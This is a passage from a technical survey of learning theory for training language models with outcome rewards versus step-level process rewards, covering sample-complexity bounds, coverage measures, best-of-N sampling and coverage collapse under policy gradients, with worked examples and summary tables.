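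$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{off}}(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}_h(s,a)}.$$

Here $d(\tau)$ is the probability that a policy produces the response $\tau$, and $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose the state records only the step number, one of two actions is right at each step, and the data-collecting policy chooses by a fair coin toss. A policy that always acts correctly takes each right action twice as often as the data-collecting policy, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$ at any length. It produces the perfect response $2^H$ times as often, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,024 for 10 steps and about 1.07 billion for 30. A hundred random responses of 30 steps almost certainly include no perfect one, but each right action appears in about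 50 of them.

With step scores, a learner can combine data about the same step from different responses, so a small $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough. An outcome reward seems to require coverage of whole responses, so many researchers considered it fundamentally harder to learn from.

### Recovering step scores from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this view is wrong for a broad class of problems. They assume that the outcome reward $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the sum of unknown step rewards $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$, and that $r^\star$ belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal R$. The learner chooses the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals:

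$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

Let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the expected total of a policy under the fitted step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Getting the error below $\varepsilon$ thus takes on the order of $H^3C_{\text{sa}}\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ responses. A learner could fit $\hat r$ on half the data, use it to fill in step rewards in the other half, and then run any algorithm that requires step rewards. The data must cover every policy this algorithm might return. A more cautious variant rates each policy by the lowest value it gets from any reward model that fits the data, so the data need to cover only the best policy.

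The proof is difficult because errors at single steps can cancel in the totals, and a new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. The *change-of-measure lemma* limits how large the total error can become under the new policy. For any function $f$ of single steps, with $f(\tau)$ denoting its sum along a response $\tau$, the average of $f(\tau)^2$ under $\pi$ is at most about $H^3C_{\text{sa}}$ times its average under $\pi_{\text{off}}$.

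A single state with two paths leading in and two leading out illustrates the idea. The paths in have accumulated errors $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the paths out have accumulated errors $q_1$ and $q_2$. Because the process is Markov, the data contain all four combinations. If all four sums $p_i+q_j$ are close to zero, then $p_1\approx p_2$ and $q_1\approx q_2$, so recombining the paths cannot produce a large error. The argument fails at states that are rare in the data, but $\pi$ visits those states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as they appear in the data.

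This reasoning requires different responses to pass through the same state. In the token-level MDP, responses that diverge never share a state again, because the state is the whole text. The last state identifies the entire response, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ becomes essentially as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$, as Jia and colleagues note when they discuss training on preferences. The theorem therefore helps with language models only if many texts count as one state, such as all the ways of writing the same partial result in an algebra problem. The step rewards and the policies must then depend on that shared state, not on the wording.

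### Advantages as process rewards

Developers often build step scores without human labels by sampling continuations of an unfinished response and counting how many succeed. The *Q-function* $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and a policy $\mu$ then finishes the response. The *advantage function* $A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$ subtracts $V^\mu(s)$, the expected future reward under $\mu$ before the action is chosen. Jia and colleagues show that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ is a valid process reward, because the expected sum of advantages under a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy stays the same.

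For text, the reason takes one line. Appending a token turns state $s_h$ into $s_{h+1}$, so $Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)=V^\mu(s_{h+1})$ and the sum of advantages telescopes:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V^\mu(s_{h+1})-V^\mu(s_h)\big]=R-V^\mu(x).$$

The result is the outcome reward minus a constant for the prompt $x$. A sum of Q-values doesn't telescope, and it rewards a response again at every step where a correct final answer is likely.

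Jia and colleagues give a two-step problem in which this misleads the learner. The first action leads to state $b$ or $c$ and gives no reward. The second action gives a reward of 1 or 0 in $b$, and 2/3 or 1/2 in $c$. The policy $\mu$ always takes the worse second action, so $b$ appears to be worth 0.

| Route, with the better second action | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
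| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values goes through $c$ and loses a third of the possible reward. Jia and colleagues conclude that using Q-functions as rewards is theoretically incorrect, but this conclusion applies to training that sums the Q-values, not to every use of a Q-function. Advantages also need care, because a learner that chose the largest first-step advantage would go through $c$ too.

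Estimated advantages have sampling error. If their root-mean-square error is $e$ on data with coverage coefficient $C$, the resulting policy can lose up to $2He\sqrt{C}$ in reward, on top of any optimization error. The estimates also contain no evidence about correctness beyond the graded continuations. Because they only redistribute the outcome reward across steps, they don't replace a judge who reads each step.

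### When the learner collects its own data

Reward-based training usually samples new responses as the policy changes, so the learner is not limited to a fixed data set. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces concentrability with *coverability*, written $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is the smallest coverage coefficient that a single data distribution could achieve against all candidate policies at once. With total reward between 0 and 1, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ responses, where $d$ measures the size of the function classes. This is within a factor of about $H$ of the bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

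The algorithm fits the reward model and the value function together, favouring combinations that predict a high reward. Fitting the reward first can leave the learner stuck on a worse action. In the paper's example, the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, and the second step earns 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A rival model assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to A or 0.39 to B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for B, but the rival wrongly ranks B above A. A learner that adopts the rival model keeps choosing B, so it never gets evidence against the model and loses 0.01 per response forever.

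Appending a token is a deterministic transition, and for this case Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that needs no separate reward model, though its sample complexity bound is of order $H^4$ instead of $H^3$. But coverability has the same weakness as concentrability. If each text is its own state and the policies are unrestricted, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of possible responses.

Step rewards can sometimes avoid this limit because the reward function has a simple form, and Chen and colleagues prove that an outcome reward can destroy this benefit in only two steps. The learner must find a hidden direction $v$ among many candidate directions in $d$ dimensions. It first picks a candidate $a$, and the two step rewards are

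$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(\langle a,v\rangle-b,\,0)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how close the guess is, and $b$ is a threshold that only the right candidate exceeds. With step rewards, the learner can use $r_2$ to tell whether its guesses are getting closer, and about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ responses suffice. The two inner products cancel in the total reward, so every wrong guess has an expected total of 2/3 and the learner has to try the candidates one by one. The number of candidates grows exponentially with $d$, and for $d=100$ the construction allows more than 600 million. This doesn't contradict the positive result, because the coverability of the problem is just as large.

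### The price of a single score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how the number of responses needed to learn from final-answer rewards in offline data depends on $H$ and $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. In their setting, on the order of $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ responses suffice, where $C_{\text{sa}}$ is defined for the best policy. They also construct problems with $C_{\text{sa}}\le2$ in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses.

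This $H^4$ is not directly comparable to the $H^3$ of Jia and colleagues because the reward scales differ. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so the total can reach $H$. An error of $\varepsilon$ on that scale is an error of $\varepsilon/H$ when the total lies between 0 and 1, which turns $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ into $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Conversely, the bound of Jia and colleagues becomes $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ on the larger scale. Even when both totals lie between 0 and 1, the settings differ because each step in Ren and Xie's can contribute at most $1/H$, whereas Jia and colleagues let a single step carry the whole reward.

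The hard problem is again a chain with two actions per step and random data. On the 0-to-1 scale, its label is a random pass or fail, and each right action raises the probability of a pass by $\Delta/H$ for some gap $\Delta$. With $H=30$ and $\Delta=0.3$, one right action raises that probability by one percentage point. Detecting this difference takes thousands of responses, as in the earlier example of 50% against 51%. If each step had its own pass-or-fail score, a right action would pass 65% of the time and a wrong one 35%, and a few dozen responses would be enough to detect the difference. In general, the learner needs on the order of $H^2/\Delta^2$ responses with the single label and $1/\Delta^2$ with step scores.

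Ren and Xie describe the increase in samples needed with final-answer rewards instead of step scores as a factor of $H$, not $H^2$. They compare their result with a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step scores, which is $H/\varepsilon^2$ on the 0-to-1 scale. That bound is for the worst case over all MDPs, including those with unknown random transitions. The chain and text generation have no such transitions, so $H^2$ is the better guide when the transitions are known.

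### When every step has to succeed

All these favourable results assume that step rewards add up. In many tasks they multiply: $R=\prod_h r_h$, where each $r_h$ is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Ren and Xie prove that, for this *all-success* objective, any offline learner falls short of the best policy by an expected

$$\tfrac14\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

or more on some problem in their family. The transitions are deterministic and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still at most 2. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1/8, the learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ responses, which is 256 for 10 steps and about 268 million for 30.

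Under this objective, the coin-tossing example becomes a combination lock like the one described earlier, because a failure rules out only one of the $2^H$ action sequences.

| | $H=10$ | $H=30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a random response succeeds | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| Random responses for a 95% chance of one success | About 3,100 | About 3.2 billion |
| Chosen responses needed if the score counts right steps | At most 11 | At most 31 |
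| Responses needed with a score for each step | 1 | 1 |

If the score is instead the number of correct steps, the learner can change one action at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. The exponential difficulty therefore comes from the product, not from using a single number. Ren and Xie use a coefficient $\kappa$ to measure how much a scoring rule conceals. It compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the outcomes they produce. With the product rule in this chain, $\kappa$ is at least $H2^{H-1}$, or about 16 billion for 30 steps. They prove polynomial bounds for scoring rules with suitable structure when $\kappa$ and a similar coefficient for value estimates are moderate.

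If the state includes a flag that records whether any step has gone wrong, the whole reward can arrive at the last step, and the per-step rewards sum to the correct total. But the random policy reaches the last step with a clean flag only about once in $2^H$ attempts, so the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ becomes exponential in $H$.

Proofs and programs often have this structure. One false inference invalidates a proof, and one faulty function can make a program fail every test. The bound is less of a concern when the data come from a competent policy. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it completes 10 steps without error 35% of the time and 30 steps about 4% of the time. The exponential scaling becomes a problem again on harder problems, where process rewards may help training get past the limits of the base model. A test suite that reports how many parts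 of a program work also makes the reward roughly a sum over those parts.

Adding up step scores can also mislead in such tasks, because a policy can get most steps right and still usually fail to complete the chain. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), Emadi notes that a policy with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 of 100 steps right on average but completes the whole chain only 37% of the time. Training on the product of the step scores would target the chance of completing the whole chain, but at 95% accuracy over 100 steps, the product's gradient is only about 0.6% as large as the sum's. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the policy improves.

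The table puts the results on the 0-to-1 scale and omits constants and logarithmic factors in the upper bounds.

| Result | Data | Assumptions | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Offline, totals | Additive reward in a known class, steps covered | At most $H^3C_{\text{sa}}\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ren and Xie, additive | Offline, totals | As above, each step worth at most $1/H$, suitable value functions | $H^2C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$, and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ can be necessary |
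| Chen and colleagues, general | Online, totals | Additive reward in a known class, low coverability, suitable value functions | At most $C_{\text{cov}}\,dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Chen and colleagues, two steps | Online, totals | Additive reward of simple form, high coverability | Exponential in $d$ |
| Ren and Xie, all-success | Offline, one outcome | Product of step rewards, steps covered | At least $2^{H-2}$ for an error of 1/8 |

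The favourable results combine a known reward class with an additive reward and coverage of single steps. Each exponential result lacks either the additive reward or the single-step coverage. A known reward class isn't enough by itself, because the two-step example gives an unfavourable result even though the learner knows the form of the reward. The use of offline data doesn't explain the difference either, since both kinds of result occur offline and online.

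### Checking only some steps

Between one score and $H$ scores lies the option of checking a few steps. Emadi analyses this by asking how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ was good or bad. The model treats reasoning as a Markov chain over the meaning of the text so far. Later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad start, because both can lead to the same next state. If each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of the statistical difference, measured by the chi-squared divergence, then a reliable test needs roughly

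$$n\ge\frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where $\Delta^2$ is the difference just after step $t$. Solving for the distance gives the *critical horizon* $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$, beyond which $n$ outcomes cannot settle the question. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2=0.1$, it is about 110 steps for $\eta=0.9$ but only 32 for $\eta=0.7$.

A check at an intermediate step restarts the decay, so the longest unchecked stretch determines the worst case. If all steps blur equally, even spacing is optimal. For a chain of 100 steps with $\eta=0.7$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, the formula gives:

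| Intermediate checks | Longest stretch | Minimum samples for the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About $3\times10^{16}$ |
| 1 | 50 | About 560 million |
| 3 | 25 | About 75,000 |

With three checks, a million samples are therefore enough for every step. If some steps lose more information than others, the best schedule places each check as late as the sample budget allows, which puts more checks where information is lost fastest. To keep the sample size polynomial in $H$, the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to $H$.

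Emadi attributes the contrast with Jia and colleagues to concentrability, which grows exponentially in this setting. The two results also bound different quantities. Jia and colleagues bound the loss in reward, while Emadi bounds how hard it is to judge a step. In the example without checks, the earliest step changes the probability of final success by at most about three in a billion, so misjudging it barely affects the current policy's performance. Judging it correctly matters if the step's validity counts in its own right, or if the policy changes so that later steps no longer mask the step's effect on success.

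Emadi also argues that sampling many continuations helps little. If their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, any number of them is at most as informative as $1/\rho$ independent ones, so at $\rho=0.2$ even 500 continuations are only as informative as about five. This limit applies when the goal is to learn about other texts as well. More continuations do keep improving the estimate of a single unfinished text's value, because continuations that a model samples separately from the same text are independent given that text.

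### Feedback in words

A written comment can contain more information than a numerical reward. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that makes repeated attempts at one problem and receives only text, never seeing the reward. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the problem and discards those that contradict the feedback. The paper's measure of difficulty, the *transfer eluder dimension*, is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which, for each new attempt, two hypotheses agree with the feedback on all earlier attempts but predict clearly different rewards for the new one.

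They work this out for a solution of $L$ steps with $S$ options per step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last two columns give the leading terms for $S = 2$.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | $L=10$ | $L=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | $S^L$ | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | $SL$ | 20 | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 10 | 30 |
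| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the learner knows where the first error is, it can vary that step until the error moves to a later step, so it needs at most about $S$ tries per step. Compilers and proof checkers often report this location. The all-success objective is therefore exponentially hard when the learner sees only pass or fail, but not when it is also told where the first error is.

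The dimension can be converted into a bound on the number of attempts needed. Xu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall of their algorithm, HELiX, over $T$ attempts grows at most as $T^{\alpha}$ times the square root of the dimension, with $\alpha\le3/4$. At $\alpha=3/4$, the number of attempts needed for an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is at most on the order of the squared dimension divided by $\varepsilon^4$. This bound is still polynomial in $L$ for the last three kinds of feedback.

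The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is in the learner's set, that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies, and that it can judge whether a comment fits a hypothesis. The comments may be noisy, but on average they must fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Confident but wrong criticism violates this condition. The theory covers a model improving its attempts at one problem within its context, so it doesn't show how many comments a model needs when training changes its parameters across many problems. In experiments with Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX did better than standard step-by-step prompting.

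### Early and later experiments with step labels

The best-known experiment on step labels predates these theorems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for single steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labels covered each solution only up to its first wrong step, which is the second kind of feedback in the table above. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions from a fixed model. It chose correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, many more than a reward model trained on final outcomes did.

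The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled comparison. They trained reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which came from their large process reward model. Step labels gave better results at every data size. Part of their advantage over final-answer checking arose because that check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, but step labels also beat outcome labels that took such errors into account. The experiment used the reward models only to rank finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found similar final performance for both kinds of supervision on grade-school problems.

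Later work has shown that reward-based training can succeed without human step labels. Jia and colleagues point to methods that derive step scores automatically from outcomes, and to DeepSeek-R1, which learned directly from outcome rewards. Other experiments show the limits of a single score. Emadi cites a 2024 finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues that value networks trained on outcome rewards gave nearly constant predictions for early steps. Scoring each question separately also worked better than a single total in the ECHO guessing game described earlier, but those scores were exact, whereas a learned process reward model makes errors.

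## Theory of how the starting model sets the number of samples

The exponential sample counts for final-answer rewards arise when the learner guesses almost at random. A base model usually guesses much better, so theorists try to express the number of samples needed for training in terms of how often the base model already succeeds.

### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with *response coverage*. If $p_x$ is the probability that a policy $\pi$ writes an optimal response to prompt $x$, then

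$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_x}\right].$$

The policy needs $1/p_x$ attempts on average to produce an optimal response to $x$, and $C_\pi$ averages this number over prompts. Smaller values are better, and a policy that always succeeds has $C_\pi=1$.

*Best-of-N sampling* is the simplest way to use a base model's coverage. It draws $N$ responses to a prompt, grades them all and returns the best one, without changing any parameters. It misses an optimal response only if all $N$ attempts do, which happens with probability $(1-p_x)^N$. Since $1-p\le e^{-p}$ and $e^{-z}\le 1/z$,

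$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^N\big]\le\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-Np_x}\big]\le\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{Np_x}\right]=\frac{C_\pi}{N}.$$

So $N=C_\pi/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt keep the failure rate below $\varepsilon$.

| | Solves the prompt once in 100 tries | Solves it once in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| Response coverage | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses for a 1% failure rate, by the bound | 10,000 | 100 million |
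| Responses for a 1% failure rate, exactly | 459 | About 4.6 million |
| Average number of GRPO groups of 64 until one contains a success | About 2 | About 15,600 |

For a single prompt, the bound is too high by a factor of about 20, because the exact number grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ is necessary when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always solves most prompts but solves a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of them with only a small probability $s$. Coverage $C_\pi$ is then about $2\varepsilon/s$ when $s$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. To reduce the failure rate to $\varepsilon$, the model must solve half of the hard prompts, which takes about $0.69/s$ responses, or $0.35\,C_\pi/\varepsilon$.

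Because coverage is an average, it doesn't show which prompts need the most responses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per response of solving one prompt in a thousand, and a 1 in 100 chance of solving each of the rest. Its coverage is about 1,100. With 459 responses per prompt, the failure rate is 1.1%, but reducing it to 0.05% takes about 690,000 responses per prompt. A single prompt that the model can never solve makes the coverage infinite, although best-of-N still works on the others.

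Best-of-N must repeat this sampling for every new prompt, and it needs a verifier each time. Training is meant to do the sampling once and produce a model that succeeds at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call a training algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the numbers of samples and gradient steps it needs grow at most polynomially with the base model's coverage, the complexity of the policy class and $1/\varepsilon$.

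### Why low pretraining loss is not enough

A model acquires its coverage mostly in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers track this stage by the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this loss can be a poor guide to later success. They compare the distribution of the training text, $\pi_D$, with the pretrained model, $\hat\pi$, through the *coverage profile*:

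$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. A small coverage profile is provably both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do well with on the order of $N$ responses. The part of the loss that training could still remove is the KL divergence from $\pi_D$ to $\hat\pi$, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's true probability to its probability under the model. This average can be low even when the ratio is very large for a few responses, which may be the correct ones.

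For example, suppose that 1% of the solutions to some problem in the training text use the correct argument and 99% use a popular wrong one.

| | Training text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct argument | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 30% |
| KL divergence over the whole response | 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Average attempts until a correct response | 100 | 100 million | 3.3 |

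Model A has the lower loss but is useless for sampling. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the two models' losses differ by only 0.0002 per token.

A low loss per token also guarantees less coverage as responses get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le \mathrm{KL}/\ln(N/e)$, where the divergence covers the whole response and so adds up over its tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. The inequality then guarantees that the model covers 90% of responses only if $N$ is at least about $10^{44}$. The inequality is tight for some pairs of distributions, so a low loss per token can't by itself rule out needing an $N$ this large.

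The paper's main theorem shows that models trained by next-token prediction tend to have much better coverage than their divergence suggests. Suppose a response has true probability 1/1,000 and the training set has 1,000 examples. With probability 37%, the response never appears, and the model that fits the data best gives it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, yet the model misses only 0.1% of responses. The general proof uses the logarithm in the training objective. A model that gives a training response $1/N$ of its true probability loses $\log N$ in fit on that response. If it did this often, the true distribution would fit the data better, and training would not have selected the model.

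For a simplified language model with $d$ adjustable parameters on top of fixed features, the theorem bounds the coverage profile by about $d/n$ after $n$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, almost regardless of response length. The divergence can be as large as $H/(4n)$ for responses of $H$ tokens, even with one parameter. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not. Within a training run, coverage sometimes got worse while the divergence kept improving, and for large $N$ coverage better predicted pass@k with $k=N$.

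The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary one-pass gradient descent can miss the best fit, with coverage that worsens in proportion to $H$, and that normalizing the gradients fixes this. The theorem concerns coverage of the training text, so that text must contain correct responses. If only 10% of its responses are correct, the number of attempts needed rises about tenfold. No one can compute the coverage profile of an ordinary pretrained model, because the true probabilities of the training text are unknown.

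### Grading responses and generating them

A learner can generate many responses and grade only a few of them, so Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward queries and generated responses separately. They study the penalized objective, with coefficient $\beta$ on the divergence from the base model, and assume that the best penalized policy depends on $d$ known features of the whole response. This holds, for example, if the reward is a linear function of those features. They measure coverage by $C_{\text{cov}}$, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the base model's.

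Under these assumptions, coverage is not necessary for economical grading. An earlier algorithm that deliberately seeks informative responses needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries, however poor the base model. Grading a varied set of responses reveals how each feature contributes to the reward, which predicts the reward of responses no one has graded. But knowing what a good response looks like doesn't produce one. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that obtains its responses by sampling from the model must generate at least on the order of

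$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

of them, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The exponential term appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 22,000, so a response with probability one in a million ends at about 2%. A strong penalty makes the problem cheaper by setting an easier target.

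Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, searches the base model's samples for informative responses to grade. It keeps the number of reward queries polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and the number of generated responses polynomial in those quantities and $C_{\text{cov}}$. They also prove that algorithms that explore only with trained policies of the same simple form can't match these bounds in polynomial time.

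Under stronger assumptions about the features, exploring one token at a time requires the starting model to cover only single tokens rather than whole responses. The gap between these two kinds of coverage can grow exponentially with response length, as it does between trajectory and state-action concentrability.

### The base-model barrier

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a learner much less to work with. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse this case for a *linear autoregressive model*. It writes $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$, and chooses each one with probability

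$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\propto\exp\langle w,\phi(x,y_{\le i})\rangle.$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1, and training changes only the weights $w$, as in a neural network with all but its last layer frozen. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. The *margin assumption* is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than every other token after any correct beginning of a response. A larger $\gamma$ makes the problem easier.

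Suppose the base model writes the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient then raises the probability of success to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm first tries the current policy on each new prompt. If that attempt fails, it samples up to about $1/\alpha$ further responses, half of them from the base model and half at random, and trains on the first one the verifier accepts. The margin limits the number of failed first attempts to about $1/\gamma^2$, as in the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. Only those failures trigger a search of $1/\alpha$ queries, while each of the roughly $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts costs one query for the first attempt. The two costs therefore add instead of multiplying.

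For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives 20,000 reward queries when the base model succeeds once in 100 tries and about 100 million when it succeeds once in a million. If the learner may grade only one response per prompt, the formula's two terms multiply instead of adding, and the counts rise to 1 million and 10 billion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, with or without this restriction.

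To describe a whole collection of prompts, they define the *likelihood quantile* of a base model $q$:

$$\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\Pr_x[\,q(y^\star(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\,]\le\varepsilon\big\},$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the correct response. It is the success probability on the hardest prompts that remain after setting aside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with one very hard prompt in a thousand, $\mathcal Q_q$ is 1/100 for a permitted error of 1% but one in a million for an error of 0.05%. The quantile thus separates two targets that the average coverage of 1,100 lumps together. In the query count, $1/\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$ takes the place of $1/\alpha$.

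If the base model is no better than random guessing on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, the quantile falls to $A^{-H}$ and the number of reward queries grows exponentially with length. For $A=32$ and $H=128$, that is more than $10^{192}$ queries. Better pretraining does not prevent this in the worst case, because with fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, every pretraining method leaves the quantile at $A^{-H}$ on some problem. With many more examples, supervised training alone reaches an error of $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=0.1$, for instance, 10,000 labelled examples bring the error to about 1%, and getting well below that with final-answer rewards may then take exponentially many queries.

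This is consistent with the large gains from reward-based training in practice. A base model that solves every prompt once in 100 tries has an error of 99%, but its likelihood quantile is 1/100, so by the formula above 20,000 queries can reduce the error to 1%. The hard prompts are those the base model almost never solves.

Process rewards remove the need for exponentially many queries, because feedback after every token locates the first error and lets the learner search one position at a time. The number of queries then depends on the probability of the correct next token after a correct beginning, which is $1/A$ even for random guessing. The search takes on the order of $HA$ queries, about 4,100 in the example, instead of $A^H$. The theorem assumes that the step-by-step verifier never makes a mistake.

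Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic experiment with these values of $A$ and $H$, and the results agreed with the theory. They drew prompts from 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four cluster centres. Training with final-answer rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each did not improve the model on any of these four, while process rewards raised their average. The clusters share almost no input features, so success on one helps little with another.

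Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They sampled 64 responses to each MATH500 problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile for large $\varepsilon$, but for small $\varepsilon$ both estimates were zero. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail on all 64 samples 94% of the time, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean that the model can't solve the problem. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reward-based training from the effects of the rest of Qwen's post-training.

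### How training can lose its coverage

The guarantees so far assume that the learner can keep sampling from the base model. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO instead sample from the policy being trained, whose coverage can change. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can become exponentially worse while the expected reward rises, which they call *coverage collapse*.

Their demonstration uses one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/16. A second has reward 0.8 and probability 1/3, and the other 100 have reward 0 and share the remaining probability. Each response $i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$, with $\pi(i)\propto e^{\theta_i}$, and the learner knows the exact gradient

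$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi(i)\,\big(r(i)-J\big).$$

The factor $\pi(i)$ makes the gradient larger for responses the policy already writes more often. At the start $J=0.329$, so the gradient is $\frac1{16}\cdot0.671=0.042$ for the best response and $\frac13\cdot0.471=0.157$, almost four times as large, for the second-best. After one update with step size 1, the expected reward rises to 0.356, but the probability of the best response falls from 6.25% to 6.16%.

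This continues while the second response is gaining probability from the worthless ones. Afterwards the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2, which the gradient multiplies by that response's small probability. If that probability had fallen to 0.1%, with the second response taking the rest, the product would be about 200 times smaller than at the start. The reward then stays nearly flat until the best response slowly regains probability.

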